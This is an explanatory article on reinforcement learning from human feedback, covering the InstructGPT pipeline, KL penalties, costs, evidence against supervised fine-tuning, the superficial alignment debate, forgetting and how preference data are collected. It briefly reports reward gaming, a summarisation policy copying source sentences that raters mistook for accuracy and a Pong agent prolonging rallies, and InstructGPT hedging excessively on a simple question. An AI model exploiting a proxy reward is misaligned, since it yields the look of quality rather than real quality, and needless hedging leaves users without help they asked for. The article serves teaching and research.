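# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it extends fine-tuning and when it works

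## What RLHF adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second. Developers use RLHF for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define as a rule, such as helpfulness or the right tone. It usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

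### Tokens, base models and SFT

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

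A base model is trained only to predict the next token of a very large body of text, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). As a result, it continues whatever text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name and then continued with "the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training as an assistant, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences and stopped. Both models had the fact, but the base model had not been trained to treat the words as a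 question.

SFT supplies that reason. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer (often written by a person), and train the model to make those answers more probable. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 1.61 for an example answer with probability 0.2 and 0.69 for one with probability 0.5. It reaches zero only if the model is certain to write exactly that answer.

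Because p is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and each token adds its own term to the loss. Take a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.36 and the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02, most of it from the middle token. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction to adjust each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the loss falls. SFT uses the same loss as base model training, but on different text.

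### What copying examples leaves out

The SFT loss depends only on the probability the model gives the example answer. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the example answer is "The capital is Canberra." A model that gives this sentence probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, whether the other half of its probability is on "Canberra is the capital", which is just as good, or on "The capital is Sydney", which is false. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that the objective used to train on human-written summaries does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

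This point concerns the loss on a single example. Over thousands of examples, a model does learn that good answers contain few falsehoods, and SFT works well enough that nearly every language-model recipe described below starts with it. But the signal is indirect, and the training set contains only answers to copy. A developer who sees the model inventing references cannot use SFT to penalize those answers, and can only add better examples and hope the model stops. Poor examples also do harm because, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, the loss rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones.

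The loss also doesn't measure how well the model continues its own writing. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the example's preceding words, but in use it predicts from words it wrote itself. An odd choice early in an answer can create a context unlike any in the training examples, where the next choice is less reliable, and the errors may compound. Stiennon and colleagues call this a distributional shift; the usual name in more recent work, including *Sparsity Curse* (2026), is exposure bias.

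There is some direct evidence that a model's answers can improve even as its SFT loss on held-out examples gets worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on example answers and tracked the loss on examples held back from training. By that measure, the model began to overfit after one pass through the data, but they trained it for 16 passes because the extra passes improved both people's ratings and the scores from a model of people's preferences.

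The last difficulty is getting good example answers from people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, note that such answers are expensive to produce and that qualities like politeness or creativity rarely have a single correct answer to copy. In many cases people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For some tasks nobody can produce an example at all. A person cannot show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, for instance, but can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

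### The classic pipeline

RLHF derives its training signal from such judgements. Ouyang and colleagues used what became the standard version to make InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A reward is a number that rates an answer, and reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its answers receive higher rewards. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices.

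| Stage | What it consumes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A base model; about 13,000 prompts with example answers | The SFT model |
| Comparisons | About 33,000 prompts; several model-written answers to each; raters' rankings | Records of which answer a rater preferred |
| Reward model training | A copy of the SFT model; the comparisons | A reward model that gives any answer a single score |
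| Reinforcement learning | The SFT model; the reward model; about 31,000 prompts with no answers attached | The final policy |

About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for InstructGPT and then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a contractor can produce many comparisons after reading a prompt once. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

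Ouyang and colleagues made the reward model by replacing the SFT model's final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to give the higher score to the answer a rater preferred. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. They used one with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training larger reward models proved unstable.

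In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy, which starts as the SFT model, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the complete answer. An algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The process repeats with a new prompt. No person reads these answers; the reward model exists because paying people to judge them all would be too expensive. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first tried this on text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), their policy wrote two million answers in a training run, while raters supplied 5,000 judgements for the simplest tasks and 60,000 for the hardest.

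To keep the policy from drifting too far from the SFT model, RLHF uses a frozen copy of that model as a reference and reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from it. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the policy has not moved, the divergence is zero. The KL coefficient, β, sets how much reward the policy loses per unit of divergence.

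Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some basis. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on writing style, the raters judged only the style of a passage, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to preserve the reference model's ability to write coherently and stay on topic.

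Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the new policy's answers, training a new reward model and running the loop again.

### Still fine-tuning, with a different source of data

RLHF adds components to the training process, but it is still fine-tuning in the ordinary sense. It starts from a trained model and adjusts the same weights using gradients, and the finished model runs the same way as before. The developer needs the reward model and the reference model only during training.

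The update itself is a close relative of the SFT update. An SFT step raises the log-probability of an example answer. A basic reinforcement learning step does the same to an answer the model has just written, multiplied by a weight. The weight is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse, and a negative weight pushes the answer's probability down. Seen this way, SFT is the case in which every answer comes from outside the model and every weight is one. (PPO adds refinements that limit the size of each step.)

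Suppose the policy answers the earlier question about Australia with "Canberra is the capital" and "The capital is Sydney", and the reward model scores them 1.2 and −0.8. Subtracting the average of 0.2 gives weights of +1 and −1. The correct paraphrase becomes more likely even though it appears in no example, and the falsehood becomes less likely because the model produced it and the reward model scored it below average. Since the model wrote both answers, it trains in the contexts it will meet in use. According to Lambert's textbook, SFT updates the model token by token towards a particular text, while RLHF works on the whole response, indicates what a better one looks like and includes examples of what to avoid.

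The drawback is that the target is now only an estimate. An SFT example is an answer that somebody chose to write, while the reward model's score is a proxy reward, an estimate of the quality people want based only on the raters' choices. If raters had missed that Sydney was wrong, the scores in the example could easily have been reversed. Ziegler and colleagues found a mild form of this problem with summaries. Their instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and some raters seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The policy ended up copying whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people.

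RLHF also cannot reward an answer that the policy never generates. If a base model almost never produces a usable reply, there is little to reward, so the classic pipeline puts SFT first. Lambert says that RLHF needs a strong starting point and cannot solve every problem alone.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Learning from human judgements is older than language models, but the modern line of work begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, though nobody had written a reward for them. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions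 with its environment. In an early sign of how the method can fail, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It worked well for continuing passages in a cheerful or descriptive style, but for summarisation it produced the copied summaries described above. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and supervised the raters much more closely. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. ChatGPT came out later that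 year, and Lambert notes that OpenAI hinted at having used the same three-step recipe for it. In 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO) made it possible to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and many developers of open models adopted it.

### Human feedback in 2026 training recipes

People once used "RLHF" to mean all training after a model's base training. They now usually call this post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. Lambert's textbook divides post-training roughly into three parts. SFT teaches the model the format of an assistant, training on preferences shapes style and the subtler things people want, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks with checkable answers. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic test, such as running a program or comparing a result with the known solution, so it needs no learned model of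 preference. Developers are using more computing at every stage, with a growing share going to training with verifiable rewards.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained two models whose weights it released. The larger, Super, goes through SFT and then a reinforcement learning stage that uses both sources of reward, choosing the scorer that suits each task. For one set of 2,847 competition programming problems, the model's code earns a reward of 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. A reward model scores other answers. NVIDIA then trains several specialist copies, including an "alignment teacher" for conversation, trained primarily by RLHF on data that include newly collected preferences. Finally, NVIDIA trains the main model to match the specialists' token probabilities on the main model's own answers. The alignment teacher handles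 20% of the prompts in the first round of this final training and 30% in the second.

The reward model in such a recipe has changed a good deal since 2022. NVIDIA uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model receives a conversation and two candidate answers, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. Training still draws on people's choices. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) learned from a mixture that includes votes by users of a public site for comparing chatbots and synthetic data on safety. The reward model for Super's alignment teacher compares each answer with a fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B, and averages its scores on separate written criteria.

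Written criteria like these, known as rubrics, are also used directly as the reward, with an AI model as the grader. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that generates and refines rubrics automatically. Its developers trained the same 9-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the rubrics, and evaluated the results on held-out medical questions using rubrics written by experts. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint. The other training rubrics were also machine-generated, so the experiment doesn't show how either set compares with a reward model trained on people's choices. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses no preference data. Its method uses only the prompt to derive a rubric and small programs that check hard constraints, then keeps them fixed during training.

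RLHF got its name from people's judgements of pairs of answers, but much of this feedback now comes from AI, according to Lambert's 2026 lecture. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training that aims at the values in a written constitution, but also reports that the company still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert thinks work on human preferences remains part of the field, but is developing far more slowly than the rest of it and is not the industry's main focus.

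Some training recipes now omit RLHF. NVIDIA trained its smaller model, Lightning, with one stage of SFT, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and no training on human preferences.

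## Deciding whether RLHF is the right method

RLHF takes much more computing than SFT. For the largest GPT-3 model, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for the RLHF version, about twelve times as much. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.) The RLHF figure is still under 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 itself. RLHF also takes people's time. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of raters' work, plus about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

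Whether RLHF is worth using depends on the task. It helps most when people can judge answers more reliably than they can write them, when nobody can write a rule that defines a good answer, and when the starting model already gives good answers some of the time.

### Judging, writing and measuring

RLHF suits a task like summarising forum posts. A rater who would find it hard to write a 40-word summary can usually read two and say which is better. It may also be easier to train a model to judge summaries than to write them. RLHF is a poor choice for converting dates to a fixed format, because writing the right answer is as easy as recognising it. A developer might as well collect examples for fine-tuning, or write a program.

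Even when raters find outputs easy to judge, their judgements can do harm if they favour the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect this happened because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Checking that raters agree with each other and with the developer is an easy first test, but it would not have revealed this problem, since the raters were probably following those instructions.

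Summarisation also shows how a plausible rule can fail. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their raters' preferences about 57% of the time when both candidate summaries came from SFT models. When both came from RLHF models, the match fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while their reward models still matched the raters' preferences 62% of the time. A developer with a measure that kept tracking quality as the model improved could train on it directly, without raters.

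### The evidence from 2020 and 2022

Stiennon and colleagues worked with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. They trained SFT models on these summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries to use for RLHF. To test a model, they showed raters its summary beside the poster's own and asked which was better. Raters chose the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times that size.

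The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still. Raters gave 45% of its summaries the top score of seven, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. Although its fine-tuning data included no news articles, its news summaries were nearly as good as those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news, and about half as long.

Some of the gain on Reddit posts came from the RLHF models learning to write longer summaries. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before. Length explained about a third of the model's lead over SFT.

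A more serious gap is that the SFT models learned only from what Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models also learned from the judgments of closely supervised raters. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries. Their experiment therefore shows that RLHF beat SFT on the data available, but not whether spending the same money on better examples would have worked as well.

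Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from OpenAI customers whose data was not used in training. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the input, answers from InstructGPT models included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

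Those comparisons are with a base model, so they combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. For a developer who already has an SFT model, the more relevant result is that raters preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. Raters who had not supplied any training data had similar preferences, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned one small team's preferences.

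The gains came at a price, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. RLHF lowered scores relative to GPT-3 on reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), on choosing sensible endings to short passages (HellaSwag) and on French-to-English translation. Their remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the average of

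r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + γ log π(z)

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and z is a passage of the original text. The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty. The third rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight.

The extra term reduced the declines on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on raters' preferences. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. Raising β was simpler but worked less well, because it cut the reward substantially and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Keeping a policy close to the SFT model does not restore abilities that the SFT model has lost. That may be part of the reason, although Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they used GPT-3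 as the reference model.

### How good the starting model must be

RLHF can reward only answers that the policy writes, so its success depends partly on how often the policy writes a good one. If each answer is good with probability p, the chance of at least one good answer in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of a good answer | Chance of at least one in 16 samples | Samples needed for an 81% chance |
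|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 16 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 168 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | about 1,700 |

Suppose the policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, a good answer gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, and each answer is weighted by its reward minus the average. If one answer is good, the average is 0.0625, so the good answer gets a weight of +0.94 and each of the others gets −0.06, and the update favours the good one. If none is good, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. When the probability p that an answer is good is 0.001, this happens more than 98% of the time, and the compute used to generate those answers is wasted.

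Every weight is also zero when all the answers are good. If the policy is right 99% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of 16 answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they handled this when training a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has released in full. For their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts it got right more than five times. During training, they also discarded any group of answers with identical rewards.

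A learned reward model makes the condition less strict because it gives graded scores. It can distinguish a bad answer from a slightly less bad one, so the policy may improve in small steps towards answers it would almost never have written at the start. But this works only if the reward model ranks poor answers sensibly. It was trained on comparisons of answers from the starting model or similar models, and if nearly all of those answers were bad, the raters' choices provide little information about what a good answer looks like.

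SFT, then, mainly raises p by getting the model to reply as an assistant. It also teaches a reasoning model to work through a problem before answering, and Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for this, with reasoning written by other models. A model can also learn these behaviors without SFT. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to the base model. However, that base model had a head start because they had deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of its base training.

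A better starting model also seems to lead to a better result. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on an SFT model and on the same model after DPO, which trains on comparisons directly. The average score on ten benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 71.9 for the SFT model and from 72.7 to 74.1 for the DPO model. The DPO model stayed ahead, though these were single runs, so the exact gap is not reliable.

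SFT can also produce a worse policy if its examples are too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the ordinary SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27%, although the ordinary SFT model had learned from about 13,000 prompts. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

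Adding well-chosen training data can improve one skill but weaken another. In a trial for Olmo 3, a model trained on 100,000 reasoning examples scored 35.7 on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs". Adding up to 100,000 examples of such instructions raised that score to 70.4 but lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4 to 25.0. Reinforcement learning would then have had to make up the loss in programming, starting from a lower p. An SFT model that writes almost the same answer every time causes a related problem, because raters and reward models have little to compare.

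### Does preference training only change style?

If SFT brings out what the base model can already do, RLHF may only improve how the model presents its answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a strong version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for the later training.

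They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Bard's 58% of the time, and that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

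The result was striking for 1,000 examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models. Counting ties as successes also slightly overstates LIMA's performance. The prompts were mostly open-ended requests where format and tone matter a lot, so the test could not show much about harder abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested these by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific training worked far better on school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Similarly, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in stylistic tokens but concludes that reasoning may be less superficial.

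Recipes that publish scores after every stage give a more direct answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then DPO on comparisons, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3's Instruct models went through the same three stages, with an AI judge supplying some of the rewards in the last one. Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and the final stage. The two projects ran some tests differently, so the numbers are best compared within a cell.

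| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 80.8 → 85.7 → 86.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| Chat, judged by an AI (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
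| Factual recall (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

The chat scores rise most at the DPO stage, as the "just style" view would predict. But mathematics scores also rise by 9 to 12 points, which a friendlier tone cannot explain. Format may explain some of this gain, since Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in their tables came from models failing to follow the format a test required, or from repetitive errors. However, safety scores fell at the DPO stage in all three models, and the mathematics score of the largest Tülu 3, with 405 billion parameters, dropped from 63.4 to 59.9 before the final stage raised it to 67.3.

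Factual recall barely changed in Tülu 3, which fits the part of the hypothesis about knowledge. Preference comparisons can teach a model to use what it knows more carefully, but they contain few new facts.

Ettinger and colleagues also have evidence that DPO can extend the range of problems a model can solve. After DPO, their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was more likely to answer competition mathematics problems correctly at least once in up to 32 attempts. If DPO had only made the model choose more consistently among answers it could already produce, this improvement should have shrunk as the number of attempts increased.

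However, these results don't isolate the effect of human feedback. In Tülu 3, an AI judge chose the preferred answers, and some of the answers compared came from other models, which may account for part of the gain in mathematical ability. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a strong model and each rejected answer from a weak one, without anyone judging the pairs. The results show that training on comparisons can improve more than style, but human raters might have produced a different pattern of gains.

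Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute has dragged on partly because nobody had defined its terms. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights θ, reaches score δ on task T

The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. Under this definition, adaptation is superficial if a task that would otherwise need a very long program needs only a short one once the model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit on that length.

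The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following on three models, including two from the Olmo 3 family. Some programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Reaching the best scores from a base model could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training the same scores needed programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Both camps can find support in these results, since base training makes the abilities available and post-training makes them far easier to access.

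This matters more to someone deciding whether to use RLHF than where the model first learned an ability, because a user gains nothing from a correct solution that the model produces once in a thousand attempts. Style also has value of its own. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert points out that an answer that opens with a definition and then sets out the steps is easier to use than the same facts in one block of prose. Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks RLHF has only partly outgrown its reputation. Some developers did improve chat scores while making their models worse at mathematics and programming. The Olmo 3 team passed over versions with the highest chat scores and released one that was better at mathematics, programming and reasoning.

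### More examples, or an automatic check

Before paying for comparisons, a developer can try fine-tuning on better demonstrations. This works well when the model lacks a format or habit that a few people can demonstrate. Zhou and colleagues found that their model, LIMA, could hold a conversation even though its fine-tuning data contained none, and that adding just 30 handwritten dialogues made its conversations much better.

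In further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues found that adding examples without making the prompts more varied brought sharply diminishing returns. They used ChatGPT to rate the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average rating by about half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange answers, which cover many kinds of question, also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, which nearly all explain how to do something, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways.

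At some point imitation may stop helping. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT, on answers from Qwen3 32B, a model that averaged 83.2 on the same tests, lowered the score to 64.5, with losses on all ten. They then used DPO to train the original model to prefer those same answers to ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model, and the score rose to 72.9. They suspect that the Qwen3 32B answers were worse than examples the model had already learned from, so copying them made it worse, while the contrast with much poorer answers still provided a useful training signal. This is a single case, but it suggests that if another round of SFT on good examples lowers the scores, training on comparisons may still help.

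Where a program can check the answer, a verifiable reward is usually the better choice because it avoids the cost of raters and the errors of a reward model. The gains can be large, but they vary between models. The last stage of training raised Olmo 3.1 Instruct's score from 23.3 to 57.9 on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last stage contributed much less to Tülu 3, where the 70-billion-parameter model's average score did not change.

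A pass-or-fail check works only if the starting model already passes sometimes, because a near miss earns the same reward as nonsense. It also rewards only what it checks, so other qualities can get worse. When Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, even though they used an AI judge for chat alongside the automatic checks. A developer of a coding assistant might therefore use tests to reward working code and keep preference training for the explanations.

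### Generalisation and forgetting

Another possible reason to choose reinforcement learning is that it may do less damage to what the model already knows. Fine-tuning on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call forgetting, and the new skill can fail on problems unlike the training examples. Since 2025 many researchers have summed up the difference as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". The phrase comes from Chu and colleagues, who compared the methods on synthetic tasks, and later work reported a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). *TMS* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning led to substantially less forgetting.

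*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which presents a method for recovering abilities lost in SFT, supports this on a narrow point. The paper considers using the method on reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family that had gone through further reinforcement learning, but those models had lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions, as measured by IFEval, so there was little to recover.

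A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers. In SFT, the push on a token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.999. Example answers by other writers contain many low-probability tokens, far more than the model's own answers do, and training the model to produce them can disturb behaviour unrelated to the task.

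If this is right, SFT on text more familiar to the model should also cause less forgetting, and there is evidence that it does. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews studies in which SFT did less damage when the examples were close to what the model would have written. It also describes a method from Shenfeld and colleagues in which a teacher model that has seen the example answer guides a student model through answers the student writes itself. The method reduced forgetting without using a reward. *InfoSFT* (2026) keeps the fixed examples but weights some tokens more than others, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting in mathematics, programming and reasoning. So a developer whose only worry is forgetting has cheaper options than RLHF.

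The claim about generalisation is less well supported. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that some of the comparisons trained the SFT models only briefly, used examples of uneven quality or started from small or early base models, all of which could make SFT look worse than it is. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether a new skill carries over to unfamiliar problems. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's abilities. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites studies in which it improved a model on some problems but made it worse on others, and reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

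Much of this research used verifiable rewards, and its findings may not carry over to rewards based on people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues saw losses on reading and translation, but they measured them against the base model rather than SFT, so their results don't show whether the findings carry over. Tülu 3 gives a clearer reason for caution, because the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 85.5 after training on preferences and verifiable rewards, even though the preference data included prompts about safety.

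## Collecting the comparisons

A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so errors at this stage carry through to the finished policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early collection at Anthropic, whose helpfulness data is public as HH-RLHF. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent open dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 samples. The two teams made different choices at almost every step.

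### Prompts and the models that answer them

Bai and colleagues had raters write their own prompts. A rater chatted with a model about any task they liked, saw two answers at each turn, chose one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The raters know what they meant to ask, but the prompts may reflect a small group's interests. At one point, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data.

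For a second dataset, on harmful behaviour, raters tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues believe this made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to continue each conversation from the better answer.

Wang and colleagues instead took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat, and sampled them to cover a range of languages, topics and levels of difficulty. About 22% of the samples involve programming, 12% science and mathematics, and 20% languages other than English. Such prompts are closer to what people ask chatbots in practice, but they go out of date. The ShareGPT prompts date from before April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that users asked for simpler things then because they expected less of the models.

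The next choice is which models write the answers. Bai and colleagues mostly used versions of their own 52-billion-parameter model, while Wang and colleagues used 17 models and always paired answers from two different ones. Answers from the developer's own policy resemble those the reward model will score during training, but they can be hard to tell apart. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same RLHF policy, to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest comparisons. Pairing different models makes the choice easier, but the reward model may learn to recognise features typical of one model's answers instead of their quality.

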